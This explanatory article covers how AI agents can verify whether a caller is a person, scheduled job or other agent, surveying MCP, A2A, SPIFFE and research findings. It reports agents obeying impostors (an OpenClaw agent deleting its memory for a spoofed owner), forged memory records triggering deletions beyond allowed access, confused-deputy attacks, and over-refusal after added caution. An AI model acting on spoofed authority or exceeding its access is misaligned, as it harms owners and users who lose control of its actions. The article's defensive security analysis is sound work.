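# Verifying what kind of caller is addressing an AI agent without trusting self-declared labels

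## What a caller's class is and why a label does not establish it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by sending an email, querying a database or paying a bill. The caller is whatever sends a request directly to the agent, and its source class is the kind of caller it is, such as a person, a program on a timer, another agent or an outside organisation. The right response to the same request can depend on the caller's class. A caller can state its own class in a field, a display name or a sentence, but nothing stops it from stating the wrong one. The verifier, the component that assigns the class before the agent acts, therefore needs evidence that the caller could not have written itself, such as a signature from a party that the agent's operator already trusts.

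### How requests reach an agent

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, separates agents from chatbots by their ability to act on decisions that the model makes while it runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind this. A host program shows the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, and the host executes it and returns the result, which may influence the model's next step. In that loop the agent sends requests out, and most work on agent identity concerns how the service receiving them can identify the agent and the party it acts for. When the agent is itself the service, the same standards apply, but the agent uses them to identify its callers.

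Chat is the most familiar way to reach an AI agent. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, connects a model to messaging channels, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which both owners and strangers could reach OpenClaw agents through the chat service Discord and by email. OpenClaw also starts turns without a message from a person. By default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and scheduled jobs start further turns at set times. The model receives these prompts as text, just as it receives people's messages.

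Programs usually call an agent through an application programming interface (API). The caller sends an HTTP request made up of headers and a body. The headers are short fields that carry things like addresses and credentials, and the body carries the content. The caller writes both parts, so putting a value in a header does not make it trustworthy. Headers matter because callers conventionally use them for credentials that a server can check.

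Developers mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect AI applications to tools, with the application as client and the tool as server. An operator can also expose an agent as an MCP server, in which case the client is the caller. An MCP request can include the client's name and version in a field called `clientInfo`. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender reports this field itself, the protocol does not verify it, and implementations should not rely on it for security decisions. The July 2026 revision also removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers must now treat each request on its own and may not infer the client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection, so evidence of the caller's class must be available for every request.

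Real credentials are optional in MCP. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification made authorisation explicitly optional. The current specification lists it among the components implementers may include and recommends it for HTTP connections. Under it, programs that communicate over a local pipe take their credentials from the environment they run in.

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the party receiving a request is always an agent. The A2A specification defines the client as an application or agent acting for a user or another system, and gives each message a role of either "user" or "agent". According to Google Cloud's *Role* reference page, "user" means only that the message travels from client to server, so a script sends the same value as a person's chat client. An example request in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), for a toll-free driving route to San Francisco airport, has `ROLE_USER`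 in the body and the credential in a header. Under A2A's enterprise guidance, message bodies carry no user or client identity, and the server must authenticate every incoming request from its HTTP headers.

A2A agents also publish a description of themselves, called an agent card, which they can sign. The card describes the agent that receives the call, so even a valid card is no evidence about the caller. Ghumare points out that when a client checks the card of the agent it is calling, the signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

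### One sentence from five callers

The operator of a purchasing agent that can pay its company's invoices has good reason to treat callers differently. If a supplier's bank details changed last week, the agent can ask a person at a keyboard about the change and act on the answer. A nightly job has nobody present to answer questions, so it should be able to trigger only payments that someone has already approved. An outside company's agent may submit an invoice but should not be able to order its payment.

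The agent receives the text `pay invoice 4471, caller_type: human` five times:

- (a) An employee types it into the company's chat app.
- (b) A nightly job sends it to the agent's API. The job's developer copied the field from a request that had worked.
- (c) Another company's agent sends it over A2A.
- (d) An employee's browser agent, software that reads web pages and clicks on them for her, submits it through the purchasing agent's web page, using her logged-in session.
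- (e) An internal agent relays it, because an employee asked that agent to get the invoice paid.

The label is correct only in (a), but the other cases need not involve a lie. The developer in (b) was careless, and in (e) the label fits the originator, the party whose request started the chain, while the direct caller is a program. The five strings are identical, so any procedure that uses only the string must return the same class for all five. If it returns "person", it will be wrong in at least four cases. This limit applies even to a better model, whatever experiments find about how models treat labels in text, because the differences between the cases lie outside the message.

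### Class, identity, authorisation and intent

A caller's source class is the kind of thing calling directly, such as a person, a scheduled program, an internal agent or an outside agent. The operator chooses the list of classes and may want finer divisions. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, is seeking baseline requirements for trust in agents, including identifying them, distinguishing them from people and establishing what someone has delegated to them.

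A caller's identity, unlike its class, picks out the particular caller, and a verifier can know one without the other. If a finance team's members, scripts and agents all use a single API key, the verifier can tell that a request came from the team's account but not whether a person or a program sent it. Shared keys are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Conversely, a company's job scheduler could vouch that a request came from a scheduled job but withhold the job's name. The verifier would then know the class in (b) and could apply the rule for nightly jobs.

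Authorisation concerns what the caller may do. An intern who writes to the purchasing agent in the chat app is certainly a person, and the agent's operator may know her name, yet she may have no authority to pay anyone. A token that permits its holder to pay invoices may not show who the holder is or what kind of caller it is. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication from authorisation because knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a given human or task. An operator can make permission depend on class, as the purchasing agent's operator does, but somebody must still establish the caller's class.

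Intent, what the caller is trying to bring about, is the hardest of the four to check. An employee with full authority may order payment of a forged invoice that she believes is real. The verifier can correctly establish her class, name and permissions, yet the payment would go to a thief, which she does not intend. Intent is even harder to check with AI callers because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, the same model weights can give different outputs on the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Sometimes, though, intent is the only one of the four that a message reveals. If an unsigned email pleads for invoice 4471 to be paid before Friday and warns that deliveries will otherwise stop, the sender's aim is fairly clear, but there is no evidence of who or what sent it, or of any right to ask.

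Case (d) shows why these should be kept separate, since only the caller's class is wrong. The employee's session supplies the right identity and permissions, and she may want the invoice paid. South reports that agents' actions often cannot be told apart from those of the users they serve, and that agents which operate visual interfaces bypass the controls that services build into their APIs. Biometric Update similarly quotes Dominic Forrest of iProov as saying that with only a passkey or a password, "you have no way of knowing" whether the human or the agent gave the authorisation. His company sells face verification and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point does not depend on its product.

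### A display name taken for an owner

The best-documented failure of a self-declared label in a live agent concerns who owns the agent, a question related to the caller's class. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks probing OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email and the ability to run system commands. A researcher repeatedly asked one agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. The attempt failed because a Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes, and Ash detected the mismatch.

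Then the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, or the warnings it had built up about this user. It inferred from the display name and the tone of the conversation that the user was its owner, and made no further check. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool configuration, character definition and records of its dealings with people. The impostor was also able to change the agent's name and reassign administrative access. According to the written summary, Ash also complied with a system shutdown, but according to the screenshot's caption, it only began to prepare one.

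The researcher's user ID was the same in both channels, but in the second Ash had no record to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can make the comparison in any channel. They call this a partial remedy because it depends on Discord, and an agent may work across platforms that offer no such stable identifier. One successful attack on a single agent doesn't show how often such attacks work. A more capable model might have treated the messages as suspicious sooner, but it would still have needed something to check the name against.

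Moving the check out of the model does not help if the new check relies on the same label. In June 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD (2026), recorded a flaw in OpenClaw's `allowFrom` feature, which controls which accounts may reach the agent. Versions before 2026.5.7 matched Discord accounts by their changeable display names instead of their fixed user IDs, so anyone who copied a listed name could reach the agent. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) describes the equivalent flaw for the workplace chat service Slack. Both flaws repeat Ash's mistake in ordinary deterministic code, and exploiting them takes no persuasion.

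A fixed user ID would have removed this particular vulnerability, but it identifies only an account, which doesn't establish theVIP caller's class. The agents in the study sent and received messages on the same Discord servers as the humans, so a verifier would also need a trustworthy record of which accounts belonged to people, and some reason to think that only those people were using them.

### Signatures, certificates and tokens

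Public-key signatures generally provide better evidence than a display name. A program generates two linked keys: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can give to anyone. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which accepts if the matching private key produced *s* from exactly that message and fails if even one character has changed. With the schemes in normal use, forging a signature without the private key would take an impractical amount of computing.

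A successful signature check proves that something with access to the private key signed the message at some time, but it does not show who or what that was, or whether the message is new. An eavesdropper could record "pay invoice 4471" with its valid signature and send both again tomorrow. Verifiers prevent this by giving the caller a fresh random number to sign, or by requiring a timestamp and a unique identifier inside the signed message.

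A certificate connects a public key to a name. An issuer checks the applicant and signs a statement that the key belongs to, for example, `jobs.example.com` until a certain date. The verifier checks the certificate using the issuer's public key, which it already holds, then asks the caller for a fresh signature that matches the key in the certificate. The verifier needs this signature because certificates are public and anyone can send a copy of someone else's. The result is only as reliable as the issuer's checks, and it establishes the caller's class only if the issuer wrote the class into the certificate or gives certificates of that type to only one kind of caller.

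Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind `https` addresses. In ordinary TLS, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the private key, and the two sides agree on secret keys to encrypt what follows. This authenticates the server to the client, so A2A's guidance advises clients to check the certificate of the agent they are calling. An agent that needs to authenticate its callers can use mutual TLS, in which the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key, and the agent's side of the connection verifies both.

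Many systems use bearer tokens instead, which work for anyone who holds a copy. The simplest kind is an API key, a long random string that the server recognises. More elaborate tokens contain claims, such as a user name, a list of permissions and an expiry time, signed by the issuer. The signature proves that the issuer wrote the claims, but not who is presenting them. Surapani and colleagues note that a service receiving a static API key cannot tell whether a call comes from the intended agent, comes from a compromised one, or was induced by an attacker who planted instructions in the agent's input. A web browser's session cookie is normally a bearer token too. The site issues it after login, and the browser attaches it to each later request.

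With proof of possession, someone who copies a token, for example from a log file, cannot use it. The issuer ties the token to the caller's public key, and the caller signs the details of each request with the private key. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the token and the caller's signature on the request. But this proves only that the caller controls the key. An employee's laptop may let any software she runs, including her browser agent, use the key stored there. A caller can also deliberately give its private key to another program, unless the key is stored in hardware that prevents its export.

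### Testing a value before relying on it

Every method of establishing source class relies on a value that the verifier reads. It matters who chose that value, who vouches for it, and what must be true of other parties or systems for it to count as evidence of the class. These last conditions are the method's trust assumptions.

| Value | Who chose it | Who vouches for it | What must be true for it to establish class |
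|---|---|---|---|
| `caller_type: human` | The caller | Nobody | The caller is honest and makes no mistake |
| MCP `clientInfo` | The client or its developer | Nobody | The client reports its real name, and only one kind of caller uses that client |
| Discord display name | The account holder | Nobody | The holder has not copied a name, and the name belongs to a known kind of caller |
| Discord user ID | Discord | Discord | The operator has recorded the right ID and class, and nobody else operates the account |
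| Shared API key | The key's issuer | The key's issuer | Every copy is with the same kind of caller |
| Client certificate, with mutual TLS | The certificate's issuer | The certificate's issuer | The issuer checked the class before signing, and no other kind of caller can use the private key |

The session cookie in case (d) does well on the first two questions because the web application chose it after a proper login and recognises it on every request. But the cookie establishes that a person is calling only if the employee alone operates her browser, and she has let software operate it on the night invoice 4471 arrives.

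## Why the model cannot settle the class from the text it reads

The model behind the purchasing agent has more to go on than the string about invoice 4471. It also has the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, stored memory and the results of earlier tool calls, and an operator might hope that a capable model could work out the caller's class from all of this. Honest messages do contain clues. An employee is likelier to type "can you sort out 4471 today?", and a nightly job is likelier to send a block of structured data. How far a message *t* should change the odds that a person sent it depends on a ratio:

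odds(person | *t*) = odds(person) × P(*t* | person) / P(*t* | program)

The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is from a person and from a program, can be far from 1 while each writes in its usual way. A program that copies a person's phrasing moves the ratio towards 1, and at 1 the text adds nothing to what the model already assumed about its callers. Copying takes very little effort now that programs can generate fluent text, so style can help to sort callers only when they have no reason to imitate one another.

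### A single sequence with markers in it

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, writes an agent's input as S‖M‖T, where S is the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, M is the memory records, and T is the tool outputs. User messages join the same sequence. The program that runs the model, called the host, separates the parts with role markers that mean roughly "system", "user" or "tool".

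An outsider normally cannot write these markers, because the host adds them when it assembles the input, and a sound implementation treats any text that imitates a marker as ordinary text. But anyone who can get text into the sequence can write that they are an administrator, or that the finance director has approved the payment. Leong makes the same distinction, in that an attacker who controls a memory record controls every claim of authority inside it, but not the role metadata or any check that runs outside the model.

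The model can learn little about source class even from a genuine role marker, because the marker only shows which slot the host put the text in. All five requests to pay invoice 4471 could arrive in the user slot, since each is an incoming message that starts a turn. A more specific marker, such as "scheduled job", would help only if the host already knew the class.

Models also follow the markers less closely than the design intends. Researchers can study this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from the model's internal state while it processes that text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes on identical web text under different role markers, so the classes differed only in their markers. They then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The probes still gave these messages a 76–88%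 probability of being user text. Plain statements about who was speaking had a similar effect. The four models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

Leong's probes identified whether text carried system, user, retrieved-document or memory formatting with 97.5–100% accuracy on four open-weight models, where guessing would give 25%. When Leong removed the role markers and delimiters, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes had been reading the formatting. This result is compatible with the earlier, seemingly opposite finding if the model's internal state reflects both marker and style, and style tends to override the marker when they conflict.

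Leong also tested two models for a more abstract representation of source, following a plan fixed in advance. The probes separated two wordings of the same source, such as "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order", as accurately as they separated different sources. Accuracy in the model's earliest layer was also high enough to trigger a stopping rule. Leong therefore treats the test as uninterpretable, which leaves open whether such a representation exists. Even a successful probe would not show that the model uses the information when it chooses an action.

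### Forged authority in an agent's memory

Leong's main experiments use a file-management assistant with a delete tool. The attacker can write to the assistant's memory but cannot change its system prompt. The memory contains a genuine record with an instruction to preserve a directory, and a forged record with an instruction to delete it and a header marking the record as high-authority. The system prompt tells the assistant to consult its memory and does not forbid deletion. Leong counts the model's delete calls, which go to a simulated backend, so no files are lost.

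With one fixed wording that named the directory, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the delete call in every trial when the order had the authority header, and in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively, when it did not. In a control experiment, Leong removed the preservation record and put into memory a casual request from a colleague, with a reason for the deletion but no claim of authority. All ten models complied, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials, and six complied more often than with a forged record. Much of the effect is therefore due to the models' readiness to act on unverified text, regardless of the rank claimed in it.

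A false claim of permission can still lead a model to exceed its access. In another control, the system prompt gave the assistant read-only access and a user asked for the deletion. When a memory record contained a false claim of temporarily elevated permissions, GPT-4.1-mini deleted in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. None of the models made a delete call when given an equally long practical justification for the deletion instead.

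To see how far the result depended on one wording, Leong wrote 50 varied forged records and tried them on 29 endpoints, meaning models as served under particular names. The same 14,294 valid trials give three very different rates:

| What counts as a deletion | Status of the rule | Mean rate across endpoints | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delete call whose directory argument contains the protected path | Fixed before data collection | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
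| A delete call that would cover the protected directory, including one on its parent | Chosen after seeing the data | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
| Any delete call, wherever it points | Upper bound | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

None of the 50 records named a directory, so the model had to choose one, and it usually chose the parent of the protected directory. Deleting the parent on a real file system would normally remove the protected files too, but the first rule scores it as no deletion. The second rule comes closer to measuring the harm that matters here, but choosing a rule after seeing the results can introduce bias. Without a forged record, all three rates were below 1%, so the forged records caused most of these calls. Leong picked the endpoints for availability, so none of the three figures estimates the risk for agents in general.

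### Why Leong withdrew the "detection" result

Leong asked models to analyse the record before acting. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1-mini appeared to detect the forged authority in 98.7% of trials and still delete the files in 99.3%. If that were right, the model could reliably identify an impostor but failed to act on its conclusion, and better training might be enough to fix that.

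The revised version of October 2026 withdraws this reading. The original experiment counted a response as "detection" if it contained any of ten phrases, two of which appeared in the instruction itself. Leong repeated the experiment and kept the full responses. GPT-4.1-mini deleted in all 150 trials, and every response passed the keyword test for detection. But when two other models judged the responses blind, they never both concluded that a response treated the claim as fabricated. In 149 of the responses, the keywords appeared in denials, such as a statement that there was no sign of fabrication. The model had examined the record, found it plausible and gone ahead with the deletion.

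In a further run on ten endpoints, with new records and two wordings of the instruction, models deleted in 509 of 3,000 trials. Both judges found stated doubt in only 25 of those 509 responses (12 distinct texts). The results depended heavily on the instruction's wording. Under one version, GPT-4.1-mini's responses expressed suspicion in 141 of 150 trials and it deleted in 6, while under the other they expressed none and it deleted in all 150.

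A model's stated suspicion also did not reliably indicate forgery. When Leong substituted a harmless maintenance note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it in all 150 trials and GPT-5.4 flagged it in 87. A model that has just been asked to look for fabrication may report it even when there is none. These results depend on model judges, and Leong has released no code or data with the revision.

### Putting the check outside the model

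Leong also built an external monitor, which checks memory records before they enter the model's context and tool calls before they run. Each genuine record carries an HMAC tag, a short code computed from the record and a secret key. Unlike public-key signatures, HMAC tags are created and checked with the same key, so the verifier must trust everyone who holds it. The monitor rejects a record if its tag does not match, it is more than 300 seconds old, or its single-use number has appeared before.

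For tool calls, the surrounding software issues a token that permits deletion in only one directory. The token never appears in the model's input. When the model sends a delete request, the monitor compares the path in the request with the directory the token covers.

Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a real directory tree. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned records before any model saw them. In the other 600 trials, the models made 83 attempts to delete a file outside a token's scope, and none succeeded. In 34 of these attempts, the path ran through a symbolic link, a shortcut inside the permitted directory that led out of it. A simple comparison of path names would have allowed all 34, but the monitor stopped them because it followed each link before checking.

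These tests check correctness. A record tagged with the wrong key fails the comparison every time, so 750 rejections out of 750 do not estimate how often a determined attacker would get through. Such an attacker would try to steal the key or change a file between the check and the deletion, and Leong tested neither. The tests are still useful for finding bugs. A separate set of attacks revealed that a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check because its age was negative. Leong fixed this flaw, which only someone with a valid key could have exploited.

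One figure from the monitor's trials does measure how the models behave. Leong supplied a validly tagged tool record whose text asked for a deletion inside the permitted directory, while the software held a valid token for that directory. The models made the deletion in 31 of 42 trials. Both checks had worked as designed, but a trusted component had tagged text that an attacker controlled. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a properly authenticated program induced to use its authority by someone who has none. For source class, this means that a valid tag identifies only the component that tagged the record, not who wrote the text.

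*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in tests where models could request protected actions, such as payments, and the tool checked for a proof of approval. When the proof was invalid, a Nemotron model still requested the action in 52.1% of trials and a Llama model in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests. Its check is deterministic, so it was certain to reject invalid proofs, but the request rates show how often it was needed. A false claim could still pass if it came with a valid proof from a compromised signer.

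### Source authorisation

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal version of the rule that an agent should take instructions only from authenticated sources, which they call source authorisation. At each step *t*, they divide all sources, including users, tools, files and web pages, into an authenticated set *S*auth,*t* and the rest. They then define two functions. Instruction attribution, *I*, takes an action and the model's full context and returns the inputs that acted as instructions for that action. Source attribution, *L*, takes an input and returns where it came from. The agent violates source authorisation at step *t* if:

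some input *x* in *I*(action, context) has a source *s* in *L*(*x*) that is not in *S*auth,*t*

Their example is a cooking assistant whose user has asked it to order ingredients. A recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card, and the assistant follows it. The purchase serves the user's task, but the page is not an authenticated source and had no authority to choose the card, so following the instruction is a violation.

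Their combined definition of a secure action is looser because it allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's objective, so that an agent can follow a recipe's oven temperature. Taken literally, this would also allow the choice of card, because Siu and colleagues say the purchase served the objective. The purchasing agent needs the stricter rule because, although paying a genuine invoice serves its company, the supplier's agent has no authority to order the payment.

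Both versions take the authenticated set as given. Siu and colleagues assume that login and access-control systems already exist, and they do not say how a source is added to the set. A source is also either in the set or outside it, so the employee, the nightly job, and the employee's session while her browser agent was using it would all belong. An operator who wants to distinguish source classes would need a separate set for each class and a credential that admits a source to the right one.

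The two functions are also idealisations, since nobody can determine exactly which inputs caused a model's action. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) approximates them with a model that traces the source of each part of a pending action. This model catches about 86% of attack-driven actions and wrongly blocks 6–8% of the others.

A better reading of the request itself would not make the authenticated set unnecessary, because an authorised user might ask for the same thing as an attacker. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position* using the 45 attack tasks in two agent-security benchmarks. For every task, one author devised a routine situation in which an authorised user might want the same thing. For instance, a transfer of $30,000 in small instalments could be a house buyer's down payment, split up to stay under a daily limit. One author's scenarios cannot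 show how common such situations are, but one plausible case per task is enough to show that the request alone does not settle the caller's class.

### Training models to rank their sources

The best case for relying on the model comes from training it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions in case they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) ranks them system, developer, user, tool, from highest to lowest priority. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, the model should narrow *B* to *B* ∩ *C* unless that leaves no responses, in which case it should ignore the conflicting instruction. A user can therefore ask for a shorter answer but cannot cancel a system rule.

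Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, while another model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make it break the rules. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also improved against an attack it had not trained on, in which a lower-ranked message contained a fake system message. This attack closely resembles a false caller label. The researchers also paid people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when the same model also screened the answers.

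This is a substantial improvement, and an operator should want it. Some of Leong's results are also encouraging. Anthropic's models deleted nothing in over 2,400 trials with explicit claims of authority, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted in 69.3% of trials when the request was buried in a mundane task list. Newer models may well do better.

Training helps smaller models unevenly. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) describes a language-detection task on which Qwen3-4B scored 95.8 without conflicting instructions and 4.5 with them. Training raised the second score to 70.7. On the same task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 100 without conflicting instructions, but training raised its score with them only from 0.6 to 15.2. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source, across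 450 tasks. The model's action changed in 5.4% of cases with competing evidence and 1.7% with supporting evidence. The models responded to the stated source, but untrusted statements still influenced their actions.

Another approach is to have the model doubt any claim it cannot verify. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked models to approve or refuse risky actions, each with a note saying that the action was authorised. Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the actions, but only 5% when the note also said that the claim was unverified. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 98% and 9%. Hu then told the models that an asserted authorisation was insufficient unless someone had explicitly verified it. Some still approved actions based on unverified claims, and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may follow the instruction more reliably.

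Greater caution can also look like better judgement. Zhu and colleagues showed models identical text in cases where the claim was true and cases where it was false, so no model could have told the cases apart. When they added a note that the source's identity had been verified, Nemotron's rate of acting on false claims fell from 50% to 0, and its rate of acting on true ones also fell, by 56.7 percentage points.

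Neither kind of training helps with the five requests to pay invoice 4471. If they all arrive in the user slot, a model that ranks roles perfectly will give all five a user's authority, and a model that treats them all as suspect will refuse the employee in (a) as well as the outside agent in (c).

A correct label would solve this if it survived until the decision. Hu found that when models compressed notes for memory, they lost a claim's unverified status in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. Hu therefore recommends carrying the status as structured data attached to the claim, which a gateway in front of the agent can do. The gateway must first get the class from somewhere. For the nightly job in (b), an obvious source is the company's own scheduler, which started the job and has a record of it.

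## Class from the platform that runs the caller

The company's scheduler records that it started the nightly job, but the purchasing agent cannot check those records every time a request arrives. Instead, the platform that runs the job can inspect it from outside and give it a credential to present. Engineers call this workload identity. A workload is a running program with its own identity, separate from any user's. The platform looks up facts such as which account the process runs under and which program file it came from, and an issuer signs a name based on those facts, so the job never has to describe itself.

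In the standards below, the AI agent is usually the workload that presents the credential, but here the purchasing agent checks the credentials its callers present.

### How a program gets its certificate

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity that defines a format for names and the credentials that carry them. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://corp.example/scheduled/nightly-payments`. The trust domain, `corp.example`, is the set of systems whose identities one authority signs, and the rest is a path.

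SPIRE is an open-source implementation of SPIFFE. It has a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a small program on every machine. SPIRE's own name for the small program is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI, so "node program" is clearer here. Suppose the company runs its nightly job on Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The job gets and uses its certificate in six steps:

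1. An administrator writes a registration entry for the job. The entry contains a SPIFFE ID, the machines it applies to and a list of required properties, called selectors. The selectors might be the Kubernetes namespace `payments` (a named division of the cluster) and the service account `nightly` (an account for programs).
2. The node program proves to the server which machine it is running on. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), it can send a document in which Amazon has signed the machine's identifier. The server then sends it the entries for that machine.
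3. The job starts and asks the node program for an identity over a local connection. It gives no password. The node program asks the operating system which process is at the other end, and asks Kubernetes for that process's namespace, service account and program image.
4. The node program compares the answers with its entries. If *S* is the set of selectors in an entry and *P* is the set of properties it found, the job qualifies for the entry's SPIFFE ID if and only if *S* ⊆ *P*.
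5. The node program generates a key pair, obtains a short-lived certificate for it from the server, and hands both to the job. It repeats this before the certificate expires.
6. The job connects to the purchasing agent over mutual TLS, which proves that it holds the private key. The verifier checks the certificate against the trust domain's public keys and reads the SPIFFE ID from it.

A successful check proves that the program on the connection controls a key that SPIRE recently issued to a process matching the entry. Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten standards and guidelines for agent identity and rated only SPIFFE and its close relatives ready for production. SPIFFE still has the limit they noted for agent credentials in general, because it authenticates "the container and not the content".

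SPIRE can also issue the identity as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a compact set of signed claims that a program can send in a header. The JWT is a bearer token, so step 6 does not include proof of possession in this case.

Step 2 has a known weakness on AWS. Defakto's *AWS Identity Document*, a documentation page from a workload-identity software vendor, warns that other applications on the same virtual machine could replay the signed document. SPIRE limits this by accepting each machine's document only once. If a hostile program submits the document first, the real node program fails to start. Administrators should notice that failure, but by then the hostile program can request any identity registered for that machine.

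The subset rule in step 4 also makes it easy to write an entry that is too broad. If the nightly job's entry had the namespace `payments` as its only selector, it would also match a reporting agent that another team runs there. When a process matches two entries, SPIRE gives it both identities, and the process can choose which to present. If one identity's path begins with `/scheduled/` and the other's with `/agents/`, the caller can again choose its own class, now with a valid certificate for either one.

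### Who decides what the path means

SPIFFE does not define any classes. The operator can configure the verifier to treat a path beginning with `/scheduled/` as a scheduled program and one beginning with `/agents/` as an internal AI agent. The certificate authority's signature protects the path from later changes, but it doesn't show that whoever wrote the entry chose the right path. If an administrator registers an AI agent under `/scheduled/`, the verifier will accept it as a scheduled program.

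Operators with thousands of programs often generate paths from a template. Defakto's *AWS Web Identity Token* gives an example for programs on AWS:

`/aws/{{aws_token.account.id}}/{{aws_token.principal_tags.environment}}`

The software fills in the account number and a tag from a token that AWS has signed. A principal tag belongs to the caller's role, which is a named set of permissions that programs can take on. The people who can edit that role's tags therefore decide what goes into the path. An operator could use a tag for source class the same way.

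Defakto also lists request tags among the values a template can use, and AWS copies these tags from the program's own request for a token. If a template took the class from a request tag, a program that wrote `caller_type: human` in its request would get that label in a signed SPIFFE ID. Every signature would be valid, but the class would still be self-declared. An auditor therefore needs to trace the class back to where it was first written.

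An operator can instead give each class its own trust domain, for example `jobs.corp.example` and `agents.corp.example`, with separate signing keys. A careless registration in the agents' domain then cannot produce a certificate in the jobs' domain, so fewer people are in a position to give an agent a job's certificate by mistake. The operator has to run two certificate authorities, and someone must still decide which programs belong in each domain.

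### Treating AI agents as workloads

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments). *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the group's work to AI agents. It uses the name Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) for the functions an operator needs, from assigning identifiers to monitoring behaviour. Its six authors work for Defakto, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products.

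The working group adopted the draft in 2026, and the group's version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, has replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which is not yet a standard.

The draft treats an agent as a workload that repeatedly exchanges text with a language model and calls tools. Under that definition, existing systems such as SPIFFE can identify agents without a new kind of credential. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of that identity. This rule would stop an agent from choosing between two certificates with different classes, but it covers only AI agents, so the operator would have to apply it to the nightly job as well.

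Kasselman and colleagues also describe posture assessment, a check on a program and its surroundings before it receives or renews a credential. The check can use hardware evidence, measurements of the software, configuration, or information from the platform about where the program is running. The result can affect whether the issuer grants a credential, which identifier and attributes go into it, and how long it lasts. An operator could use this step to assign the class, for instance by having the issuer give an identifier under `/agents/` to any program with permission to contact a language-model provider. But the draft does not require any particular check, and it lists "operator assertions" among the acceptable signals, so an operator's statement alone can be enough to assign a class.

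The draft calls static API keys an antipattern, a common practice to avoid. They have the problems of any bearer credential, and they usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The draft recommends credentials that expire soon, partly because an operator can then stop renewing one instead of telling every service to reject it.

Another rule is that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. When the internal agent in case (e) calls the purchasing agent, the internal agent's host program holds the private key and signs the request, so malicious text in the model's input cannot cause the model to reveal the key. The agent could still be a confused deputy, because the host would sign any payment request that the text led the model to make.

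### When a proxy ends the TLS connection

Mutual TLS identifies the two ends of one connection. Companies often put a proxy in front of a service to spread load or filter traffic. The proxy ends the caller's TLS connection and opens another to the service. A purchasing agent behind the proxy therefore receives the proxy's certificate, whichever program is calling.

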